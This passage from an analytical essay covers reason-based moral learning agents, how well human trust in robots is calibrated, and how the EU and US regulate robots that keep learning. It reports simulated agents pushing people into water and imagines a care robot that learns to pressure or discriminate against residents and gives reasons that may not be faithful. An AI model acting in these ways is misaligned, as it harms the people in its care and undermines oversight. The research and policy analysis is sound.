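GenEth learns before the robot goes to work. Baum and colleagues designed an agent that learns its reasons from criticism as it acts. Their example is a simple simulated world of squares, in which the agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and may fall into the water, and the agent can push someone off the bridge by moving onto that person's square. The agent stores reasons as rules, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, wait". It uses them like this:

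1. It finds the rules that apply to the present scene and checks whether a single next move could satisfy them all.
2. If none could, it follows the rule with the higher priority. If it has not learned a priority, it picks at random.
3. A shield blocks every move that conflicts with the chosen rule, and the learned policy picks among the rest.
4. If the agent does wrong, a "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, tells it what it should have done and for what reason.
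5. The agent adds that reason to its rules if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

Suppose the robot waits at the bridge while someone drowns. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning, and from then on the robot ranks rescue above waiting. A nurse could correct a care robot in much the same way, by saying it should have left because the resident had made up her mind.

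Baum and colleagues did not test the design. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a version and compared it with an agent trained only by rewards for rescuing people and penalties for pushing them. A program filled the role of judge, and each agent had 1,000 attempts.

| Agent | Packages delivered | Attempts in which someone fell or was pushed in | Rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
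|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns reasons | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Trained only by reward | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The agent with readable reasons pushed 44 people into the water, always on its way to rescue someone else. It didn't need to, because a drowning person in this world stayed afloat long enough for the agent to wait one step for the bridge to clear. The reward-trained agent had learned to wait. It had also learned where people would fall in and often went there beforehand, which is why it made more rescues.

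A nurse could read the first agent's rules and find its reason for every push, while the second agent behaved better but could give no reasons. Dargasz defends the first agent's priority as sound because the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to knock someone into the water. This is a fair defence of the agent's internal justification, but it doesn't make the pushes right.

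The fixed priority produced worse results when Dargasz added chance. Each time, the agent started from a scene with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge, and it had a 50 per cent chance of pushing anyone it collided with. When the chance of drowning was 10 per cent at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 attempts and pushed 456 people. When the chance of drowning rose to 30 per cent, it made only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. The rule stayed the same throughout and was equally easy to read. Dargasz acknowledges that results like these might lead a judge to reconsider the priority.

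When Dargasz placed the reward-trained agent beside its delivery point while someone was in the water, the agent also walked around the point and went to help first. It probably learned to do this because each training attempt ended on delivery, so by delivering first it would have missed the reward for the rescue. If attempts had not ended there, the agent might never have developed this apparent preference for people over packages.

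An agent with readable reasons also depends on networks to act on them. In another test, Dargasz trained the agent in a world where a person permanently blocked the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The network meant to recognise the danger had not learned about the new position, and the agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 attempts without registering any conflict of duties. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then delivered only 586 packages, because its delivery network kept steering it towards a bridge it could no longer use. It recovered only after Dargasz retrained the delivery network as well.

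Language models can also learn to state reasons. *MoralReason* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train them to apply a chosen moral framework, with rewards that depend on their reasoning as well as their answers. It reports that the models also applied the framework to cases they had not seen. Such a model can state a principle for a refusal that no rule-writer foresaw, but the nurse would still need to know whether the stated reasoning produced the refusal.

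In a design called GRACE, Jahn and colleagues put the reasons in a separate module that determines which kinds of action a learning agent may take, and add a guard that blocks all others. They illustrate it with an AI therapist whose patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The therapist does nothing because it has a rule to protect private information, including the patient's location. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy. Early implementations of the approach exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full system.

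In a harder version of their example, the patient's message also asks the therapist not to intervene. A rule to follow the patient's wishes now conflicts with the rule to report the danger, and nobody has ranked them. The module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the learning agent, which may be a neural network. A care robot in room 12 would face the same conflict if it had one rule to respect a refusal and another to prevent harm. The home could give a good reason for whatever the robot did, but until someone objected and the adviser ranked the two rules, there might be nobody who could explain why the robot had acted on that reason and not the other.

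## Whether users can tell when to rely on a learning robot

When a resident refuses to take her tablet, the nurse on the evening round has to decide whether to let the robot deal with it or go to the room herself, and she can't wait for someone to rank two conflicting rules. Her trust is well placed if she relies on the robot as much as it deserves, leaving it alone when it is trustworthy and stepping in when it isn't.

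*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a similar definition from older research on automation, in which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on a robot's pleasant voice is not appropriate, even if the robot is trustworthy.

People can rely on a robot too much or too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes many studies for still collecting only an overall rating of trust. A rating of 80 out of 100 can't show either mistake without a measure of how good the system is.

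### Measuring reliance

Suppose three nurses each watch the robot deal with 100 refusals. Left alone, it would handle 90 well and 10 badly. Each time, the nurse can let it carry on or step in, and stepping in always leads to a good outcome.

| Nurse | Lets it carry on when it is right (of 90) | Lets it carry on when it is wrong (of 10) | Mistakes that reach a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 |
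| B | 85 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 5 |

Nurse A never steps in. Nurse C steps in half the time, whatever the robot does. This halves the mistakes, but she makes 45 unnecessary visits. Only nurse B can tell the robot's good decisions from its bad ones. A study that counted how often each nurse went along with the robot would rank nurse A first. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers have used such counts to measure both trust and appropriate reliance.

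A nurse who can't judge a robot's individual decisions may still notice when its overall performance gets worse. Researchers usually test this by making a system more or less reliable and checking whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly.

Studies of when people rely on a robot also need a situation in which relying on it has consequences. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants chose before each delivery of medicines whether to let a robot make it alone or steer the robot by remote control. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial, and the study used participants' later choices to measure trust after each kind of message. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on whether a robot would get a water bottle into a bin, and lost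 $2 from their payout each time they bet on the robot and it failed.

People don't always know how much they trust a robot, so their behaviour is worth measuring. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people a second task while they supervised a robot, and measured their trust by how much attention they gave the second task. An explanation changed their behaviour at first, but after several trials people who had received one trusted the robot no more than people who hadn't. Participants didn't report these changes in trust in the surveys.

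After a robot makes a mistake, people's feelings about it can also recover faster than their belief that it is reliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that when a robot made mistakes in construction-style tasks, facial expressions and apologies made people feel better about working with it but only partly restored that belief. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring trust with both a rating scale and a measure of behaviour.

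Trust ratings are especially weak evidence about ethical conduct. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot explained why it had not left a shop with everything it was holding, and people rated their trust in its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The ratings differed between three kinds of explanation. They show which kind people found most reassuring, but not whether people would have noticed the robot breaking a norm.

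### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known experiment on misplaced trust in robots took place at Georgia Tech. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room, in some cases after first going into the wrong room and circling twice. In the conference room, the volunteer filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that when the volunteers opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs through which they had come in.

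*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Those 13 people are a small sample, but since all of them followed it, a true rate of following below about 79 per cent is implausible. By the definition above, this was misplaced trust, because the robot's poor performance made no visible difference to how far people relied on it.

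Robinette and colleagues also tested worse robot failures. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. The institute recruited 42 volunteers in all, so these further tests involved at most 16 people.

The volunteers may have had better reasons to follow the robot than the result suggests. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still be able to find the exits, and people could reasonably assume that the building's owner had installed it for emergencies. The researchers suspect that the volunteers, under time pressure, saw the robot as an authority figure.

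Other experiments have found almost the opposite. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) placed online participants in a simulated office, where a robot led them to a meeting room after a pointless figure of eight around some cubicles. In the emergency that followed, a crowd of animated characters ran left while the robot pointed right. When the robot gave no message, only 12 per cent of participants followed it.

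Several differences could explain this gap. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people hadn't followed the faulty robot in Robinette's earlier virtual experiments either, and suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. People in the simulation could also follow the crowd instead of the robot. But physical danger can't fully explain the gap, because the smoke at Georgia Tech was artificial too. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, also mentions an exercise in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a real robot. Wagner, who worked on both the Georgia Tech study and the simulated one, warns that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency.

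Together, the experiments suggest that whether people trust a robot can depend more on the setting than on the robot's record. A nurse who sensibly ignores the care robot's advice on a quiet evening might follow it when three call bells are ringing. The experiments don't show that people always trust robots too much.

### Explanations that persuade

Nayyar and colleagues then gave the robot something to say. About 60 people heard each message.

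| What the robot said in the emergency | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it, with no reason | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages clearly worked better than silence. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", may have helped a little, but the difference could be chance. In a second experiment with 120 people, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

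The robot was equally unreliable in every group, so differences in reliability can't explain any of this rise. The most persuasive message was misleading, because the two exits were the same distance away. If Nayyar and colleagues had judged the explanations only by how much they increased trust, they would have ranked the false one best.

Explanations can also make people more likely to follow bad advice from software. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found this effect, and in which explanations did not reliably improve how well people and AI systems performed together. In one of these studies, on medical decisions, fuller explanations increased both trust and over-reliance.

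Some explanations do help users decide when to rely on a robot. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), each participant went on three missions with a robot that surveyed places for threats. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and missed any threat it could detect only by sight. The robot gave its verdict, sometimes with its confidence level or what two or three of its sensors had observed. Participants who worked with the faulty robot tended to make better decisions when its explanations were better.

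The sensor reports probably helped because they gave people something to check. Someone who hears what the camera did and didn't detect can learn to doubt the camera, whereas "I know the closest exit" sounds the same whether or not it is true. An explanation can improve reliance only if it tends to differ noticeably between good and bad decisions. If the care robot says "she often agrees later" whenever it is about to ask a second time, the nurse can't use that explanation to tell which requests to stop.

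### The robot that opened medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied a robot with two parts that could each supply an explanation. The robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One part, a symbolic planner, learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. The other, a haptic model, was a neural network that used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict what a person would do next.

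The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times, using the planner alone, the haptic model alone or both. The combination did significantly better than either part, and the two parts did about equally well overall. The haptic model did better than the planner on the hardest of the three bottles used in training, whose lid the robot had to pinch in particular places.

Edmonds and colleagues then divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four of the groups also saw an explanation: a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces on the gripper, both displays, or a written summary at the end. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action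 from eight possibilities.

| Explanation | Average trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planner's steps only | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planner's steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Showing people the planner's steps raised their trust, but showing the forces alone had no detectable effect. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that raise trust need not be the parts that make it perform well. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the two parts performed equally well overall and the haptic model's advantage was on the pinch-lid bottle. Still, the forces were important for opening that lid, and the most useful part of a robot may not produce the most reassuring display.

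The experiment can't show which group's trust matched the robot's reliability. Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, and nobody compared the trust ratings with its true success rate. If the robot opened that bottle half the time, the group with no explanation already trusted it too much, and the planner's display raised trust further.

People's predictions are better evidence than their trust ratings that explanations can help. Guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time, so people learned a good deal from watching two videos, and more from the planner's steps. These gains in prediction would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing so many pairs of groups, but the gains in trust would not. The written summary also improved people's predictions without raising their trust at all, so a manufacturer that chose its explanations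 by their trust ratings would have rejected it.

### When the robot changes and the user's picture doesn't

All these people judged a robot whose policy stayed the same. If an update changes the robot, a nurse's correct sense of when to step in can suddenly become wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot's policy may improve while its user still goes by what she saw in the first session, or its hardware may wear out while her confidence grows because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper considers overconfidence after many routine handovers the most important case, and one that a single-session experiment can't detect.

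Other users can also change the robot between one person's visits. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a robot that three users take turns to correct. Each user watches ten attempts and steps in when the robot does something unwelcome, and the program then retrains the policy. Half of each training batch comes from that user's corrections, and the rest from earlier users and the original demonstrations. By the time the first user returns, the robot has trained twice on other people's preferences. The users were computer scripts, so the study didn't test what a person would notice. A night nurse, for example, might return from two days off to find that her colleagues have taught the robot to be much more insistent.

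An update that improves the robot can still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's picture of an AI system as a rule for when to trust it and when not to. Suppose the home has 1,000 refusals, 800 from alert residents and 200 from confused ones. The old robot handles all the refusals from alert residents correctly but only half of those from confused residents, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. The nurse has learned this, so she deals with every confused resident herself and leaves the others to the robot, and no one is affected by a mistake.

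The new version handles 760 of the 800 alert residents well and 190 of the 200 confused ones, so it is right 95 per cent of the time. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the update as halving the robot's errors. But the nurse still visits the 200 confused residents, most of whom the robot would now treat well, while 40 alert residents suffer mistakes that the old version didn't make.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility* therefore argues for updates that are compatible with what users expect. A manufacturer could check the overall score and also count the refusals that the old version handled well but the new one gets wrong. But the manufacturer shouldn't always keep the old behaviour. If the nurse has got used to a robot that presses residents too hard, an update should correct this even though the robot will no longer behave as she expects.

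### Showing people what an update changed

In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, people had to decide whether their own corrections had improved a learning agent. The agent was a figure in a simple computer game, not a physical robot. It moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and scored 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. The experiment ran for five rounds:

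1. The participant watched the agent play and marked any move that should have been different.
2. The program looked through a set of ready-made policies and picked the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far.
3. It showed the old and new policies side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where their scores differed most. A fourth group saw only a notice that the agent had changed.
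4. The participant accepted or rejected the new policy, except in the fourth group, where it took over automatically.

Afterwards, participants chose whether the agent or they themselves should play the next game, which determined their bonus.

People tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. Those who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed the agent, and their trust was better calibrated. Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zhang and others in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

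If a manufacturer lists the past refusals that an update would change, it could likewise pick out the most different ones for the nurse. But unlike the game, refused tablets have no score, so she would have to judge which action was better.

The most striking example can also mislead. If a new policy scores half a point more on 17 boards and five points less on one, it is better on average, but a user shown only the largest difference would see the board where it is worse. This evidently didn't happen often enough in the experiment to cancel the benefit. In a nursing home, it would be safer to show the nurse several differences and say how common each one is.

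Physical robots are harder to test in this way because each new policy takes time to train and watch. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), people watched a real robot make three attempts, took over when they wanted to correct it, and then watched and rated the retrained version. Most thought the method was effective and adapted quickly enough. But they saw the new policy before they had to rely on it, so their understanding of the robot was never out of date, whereas the night nurse's would be.

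### Teaching people a policy

A home could also train its staff to predict the robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* proposes structured first sessions in which users learn a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It also suggests standard signals, like traffic signals, for what a robot can and can't do, so people needn't learn a new set for every model.

Narayan (2025), in the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried a method from mathematics lessons, where pupils who find and correct a mistake in a worked answer sometimes remember the subject better. Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that carried a package across a small grid while avoiding mud, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. The grids showed plain shapes in place of mud and skateboards, so people had to work out what each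 shape was worth to the robot.

Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then practised on new grids in one of three groups. The first group predicted the robot's route. The second predicted it and explained the prediction. The third saw a wrong route, usually based on a common mistake among earlier learners, and had to say what was wrong with it and correct it. People who answered wrongly saw the right route next to their own. Everyone took a test straight after practising, and 30 of them took a second test one to one and a half days later.

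Narayan had expected the group with wrong routes to do best on both tests and to remember more, but found no statistically significant evidence of either. The average scores of the two groups that explained their answers rose slightly between the tests while the first group's fell, which Narayan presents in the thesis's abstract as better retention. But a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59), and only 8 to 12 people in each group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. The method may still work, but this experiment is not good evidence that it does.

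Of the 25 people in the two groups that wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot gained and lost from each feature. They generally predicted its routes better than those who copied the demonstrations or restated the task. This way of thinking may help, or people who are good at such puzzles may think this way anyway. A nurse who realises that the care robot gains from every swallowed tablet might predict its behaviour in a new situation better than one who has memorised what it did last week.

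Such lessons would be harder to give for a real care robot. Narayan's robots had a written list of rewards and always followed the best route, while a large network may have learned something other than what its engineers rewarded. Each update would also make part of the lesson wrong, so the home would have to teach the changes and the nurse would have to unlearn the old policy. Neither of Narayan's tests measured this unlearning.

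### What the nurse can judge for herself

People can judge some of a robot's behaviour without understanding neural networks. A nurse who was in the room and knows the resident can judge whether the robot handled the resident's refusal well. She can also see whether it broke a visible rule, such as by asking a third time, and check facts it gives as reasons, such as whether the resident took her tablet late on Tuesday. The resident may be best able to say whether she felt bullied.

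With practice, the nurse can also learn which residents the robot usually handles well, if she finds out what happened after she relied on it. If she leaves the room and nobody tells her that the resident cried, a bad decision will look to her like a good one. This knowledge will stay useful only until the robot changes, and she can't count on noticing the change from its behaviour.

Other questions can't be answered during a single shift. A technician has to replay the refusal without the reason the robot gave to find out whether that reason caused its decision. The home has to collect and compare hundreds of cases to find out whether the robot makes serious mistakes less than once in a hundred refusals, or presses residents without visitors harder than the rest. Only the manufacturer can run the old and new policies on the same recordings before an update reaches the building. What the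 robot should count as success is a value judgment, and the nurse, the residents and their families should all be heard on it.

These institutions can't be there when the nurse has to decide whether to rely on the robot, so she needs their findings in a form she can use. For example, they could tell her that since Monday the robot has been giving up sooner with residents who speak slowly, and that she should check on those residents herself. That would help her much more than a notice that the software is now version 4.2, which gives her no information about when to step in.

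## How regulators approve a robot that keeps changing, and who answers for it

The nurse sees the care robot every evening and may notice after a few weeks that it has become pushier. A regulator, or an assessor working under the regulator's rules, is less likely to see such a change, because they usually examine a product before it is sold and test only the version available then. If the robot retrains every week, the home will be using its fiftieth policy within a year, under an approval based on tests of the first.

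Regulators can allow only systems that no longer change, approve a range of changes in advance, or let the robot change and monitor what it does. Most existing rules combine these approaches.

### Allowing only frozen systems

Aviation authorities distinguish most clearly between AI that finishes learning before it enters service and AI that keeps learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers only machine-learning models that are already frozen when the agency approves them.

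Under such a rule, the manufacturer would train the care robot, freeze it, test it and submit it for approval, then repeat the process for the next version. The test results would stay relevant while that version was in use. But if the robot gives up too soon on residents who speak slowly, it will keep doing so until the next version is approved, and a manufacturer facing a long and expensive procedure may leave small faults unfixed. Freezing makes updates rarer and gives someone a chance to review each one, but it doesn't make a new version any more similar to the old one.

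The rule must define learning as more than changes to the network's weights. A robot built like LEXP would pass a check that its network file had not changed, although the lessons it writes for itself alter what it does. To freeze the robot fully, the regulator would also have to freeze its stored experience, and the robot could then no longer remember that one resident likes water before her tablet. Allowing only harmless memories would be difficult, because "she took it at the second request" is both a fact about a resident and a reason to press her.

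### Approving a range of changes in advance

US law on medical devices has taken the second route since December 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices asks for three parts, which for the care robot might look like this:

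- **The modifications.** The robot may learn to wait between 5 and 30 minutes before its second request, and may choose among approved wordings. It may not learn to make a third request.
- **The protocol.** Engineers retrain the policy once a month and run it on 500 recorded refusals that they never use for training, 100 of them from confused residents. If it does worse than the approved version in either group, the home keeps the old one.
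- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the risks, for instance that longer waits will push some doses too late, and shows how the tests would reveal them.

The manufacturer has to say how far the robot's policy may change and what tests it must pass first, but it doesn't have to predict what next year's policy will be. People can often predict limits like these for a learning robot.

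A poorly designed plan can still let the robot get much worse. Suppose the protocol accepts any version that scores at most one point below the version before it. Over three years of monthly updates, the robot could lose 36 points without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the regulator approved prevents this. More updates also give the tests more chances to miss a bad one. If the tests miss one bad update in twenty, and training produces twenty bad updates over the robot's life, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one reaches residents.

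The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a similar rule. Under Recital 128, a change that may affect whether a high-risk system complies with the Act normally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. Changes that come from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43(4) makes this rule binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in the technical documentation. The Act gives far less detail than the FDA about what the description should contain, so a vague one such as "the robot will adapt to residents' preferences" might cover almost anything unless the assessor objects.

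### Watching after release

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. One reason, according to the recital on this duty reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that monitoring lets providers deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

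A robot that makes a resident cry has probably not caused a serious incident. If it puts more pressure on residents without visitors than on others, it may have breached a duty not to discriminate, but the manufacturer will find the pattern only if its monitoring plan compares the two groups. Monitoring also detects bad treatment only after it has happened. That may be tolerable for clumsy wording that engineers can change the next week, but even a good report does not help a resident who has already choked.

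A sensible regulator would therefore use all three methods in one robot. It could require the limits on force and distance to stay fixed, approve a range for waiting times, and monitor the rest. European law takes a similar approach, although the rules are spread across several texts with different dates.

### Which European rules reach the care robot

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

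The Omnibus also changed the treatment of machinery, a category that includes most robots. High-risk AI in machinery was to come directly under the AI Act, but it now comes under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, human oversight and monitoring, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus does not require the Commission to reflect the AI Act's rule on predetermined changes. The Machinery Regulation has a looser equivalent, under which a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.

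How strictly the law treats the care robot depends on what the learning part does. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body. Two of them concern "self-evolving behaviour", but only where machine learning ensures a safety function, meaning a function that protects people from a risk. Machinery that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk under the part of the AI Act that deals with products. The likely results are:

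| Design of the care robot | Probable treatment | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| A learned network keeps the arm from hitting people | Outside assessment, and high-risk | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| A fixed shield keeps the arm away, and a learned network decides only whether to press | Ordinary machinery, unless another rule catches it | 20 January 2027 |
| A network reads residents' emotions from their faces | High-risk under Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
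| The manufacturer sells it as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, directly under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |

The second row is the hybrid design that Alaieri and Vellino recommended, and the law is right to reward it as far as collisions are concerned. But the robot may then reach the market without any outsider examining how it has learned to decide whether to press a resident who has refused her tablet. Outside assessment is required only for certain categories of product, and this robot probably isn't in one of them. Its AI system may still count as a safety component under the Omnibus, which includes systems whose failure would endanger health, because a robot that wrongly leaves confused residents without medicine endangers theirs. But that alone wouldn't make outside assessment compulsory.

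If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Omnibus does not settle whether a robot that has repeatedly retrained itself still has the design it was sold with. Recital 128 suggests that learning within a planned range would not count as a change, but an older robot may never have had an assessed plan for its learning.

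### What the AI Act requires of systems that go on learning

The Omnibus left most of the AI Act's technical requirements unchanged and mainly changed when they take effect and which law imposes them. Those requirements would apply directly to the care robot if it were a medical device of the right class or if it read emotions.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes part of what it later learns from. Suppose the care robot asks lonely residents a second time more often than others. It then records more tablets swallowed after a second request from lonely residents, and in the next round of training it learns that pressing works best on them. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This provision limits how the robot learns,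 and it comes closest to addressing the unfairness in room 12. A developer could comply by sometimes not asking lonely residents again and recording what happens, or by training on equal numbers of cases from each group. Neither would help if the robot had started with a bad aim, because it could treat every group equally and still wear all the residents down.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Investigators in April could therefore look at what the robot did in February, but the logs don't have to include the training records needed to trace what it learned then.

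Other articles require some prediction and explanation. Under Article 13, the instructions must include the changes the provider determined in advance. The nurse can learn from them what kinds of change to expect, but not what changed on Monday. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it.

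Article 86 gives a person the right to ask an organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and only decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person and that the person thinks harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

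A resident's daughter might use Article 86 if the care robot read her mother's face to decide whether to ask again, but it would give her limited help. The home could deny that asking again was a serious enough decision to qualify, or that the home had made it. If those objections failed, the home would owe her "clear and meaningful explanations", which might be that the robot had classified her mother as calm and therefore asked again. She would have no right to learn which past evenings the robot had learned this from, and Article 86 sets no test for whether the explanation is faithful.

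### "Self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation matters more to an ordinary care robot, because some of its rules apply even if the learning part has no safety function. It uses the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products and so has an interest in a wide reading, argues that the phrase refers to a capability and not only to when the learning takes place. On that reading, a system that learned before release but no longer does could also count. Parts of the regulation fit a narrower reading better, such as the duty to consider hazards that will arise from the machine's "intended evolution" after sale, since a robot that has stopped learning has no such evolution. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish its official guide in the last quarter of 2026, and the chapters available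 before then were drafts.

Assuming that the care robot counts as self-evolving, these are the main requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation:

| Requirement | What it asks for | Application to the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards foreseeable from the robot's intended evolution | Prediction | Before sale, the manufacturer must consider which dangerous habits the robot could learn |
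| Tell operators about planned actions, including "what it is going to do and why" | Prediction and explanation | The robot tells the nurse that it will ask again, and gives a reason |
| Block changes to settings or rules, including during learning, that could create a hazard | Limits | The robot cannot learn to reduce its distance from a resident's face below a safe minimum |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Limits | It cannot follow a resident into a bathroom outside that space |
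| Allow people to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe | Limits | Someone must be able to undo a dangerous habit |
| Record safety-related decisions and versions of safety software | Records | The decision data last one year, and the version log five |

The duty to say why is stronger than anything in the AI Act, because it applies before the robot acts and without anyone having to complain. But the robot only has to communicate with "operators", defined in the regulation as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. That includes the nurse but probably not the resident. The robot could meet the duty by sending a message to the nurse's tablet computer that it was about to press a request on the resident in room 12, while the resident herself heard only the request. The regulation also requires the reason to be comprehensible, but doesn't require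 anyone to test whether it is the real one.

The robot keeps data on its safety-related decisions only so that the manufacturer can show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives the nurse and the daughter no right to see this data. The five-year log covers only versions of safety software that someone uploads, so it leaves out changes the robot makes by retraining itself on the premises. Another rule, however, requires the robot to collect evidence of modifications to its software.

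An investigating authority can ask for the source code if checking compliance requires it. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that people can understand. For a robot with a large learned network, this text would show how the network runs and trains but not what it has learned about lonely residents, so the authority would have to test the robot to find the habit.

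One provision requires manufacturers to adapt their protection against dangerous contact, and against the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, to the way people share space with it. The rule appears under the heading of moving parts, and its drafters probably had in mind workers beside a fast robot arm. But an authority might stretch it to cover a robot that stands over a bed holding out a tablet until the resident gives in, because that robot also causes stress by the way it moves.

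An update that made the robot much more insistent would rarely lead to a new assessment. Even an unplanned change is a substantial modification only if it makes the machine more dangerous and requires guards, protective devices, or measures to keep it stable and strong, and guards are not used to prevent insistence.

### Rules about right and wrong

These requirements cover whether the manufacturer foresaw dangers, kept the robot within bounds, recorded what it did and told people about it. None of them tests whether a decision to press a resident was justified, so a robot could satisfy them all and still treat a clear-headed resident's refusal as an obstacle.

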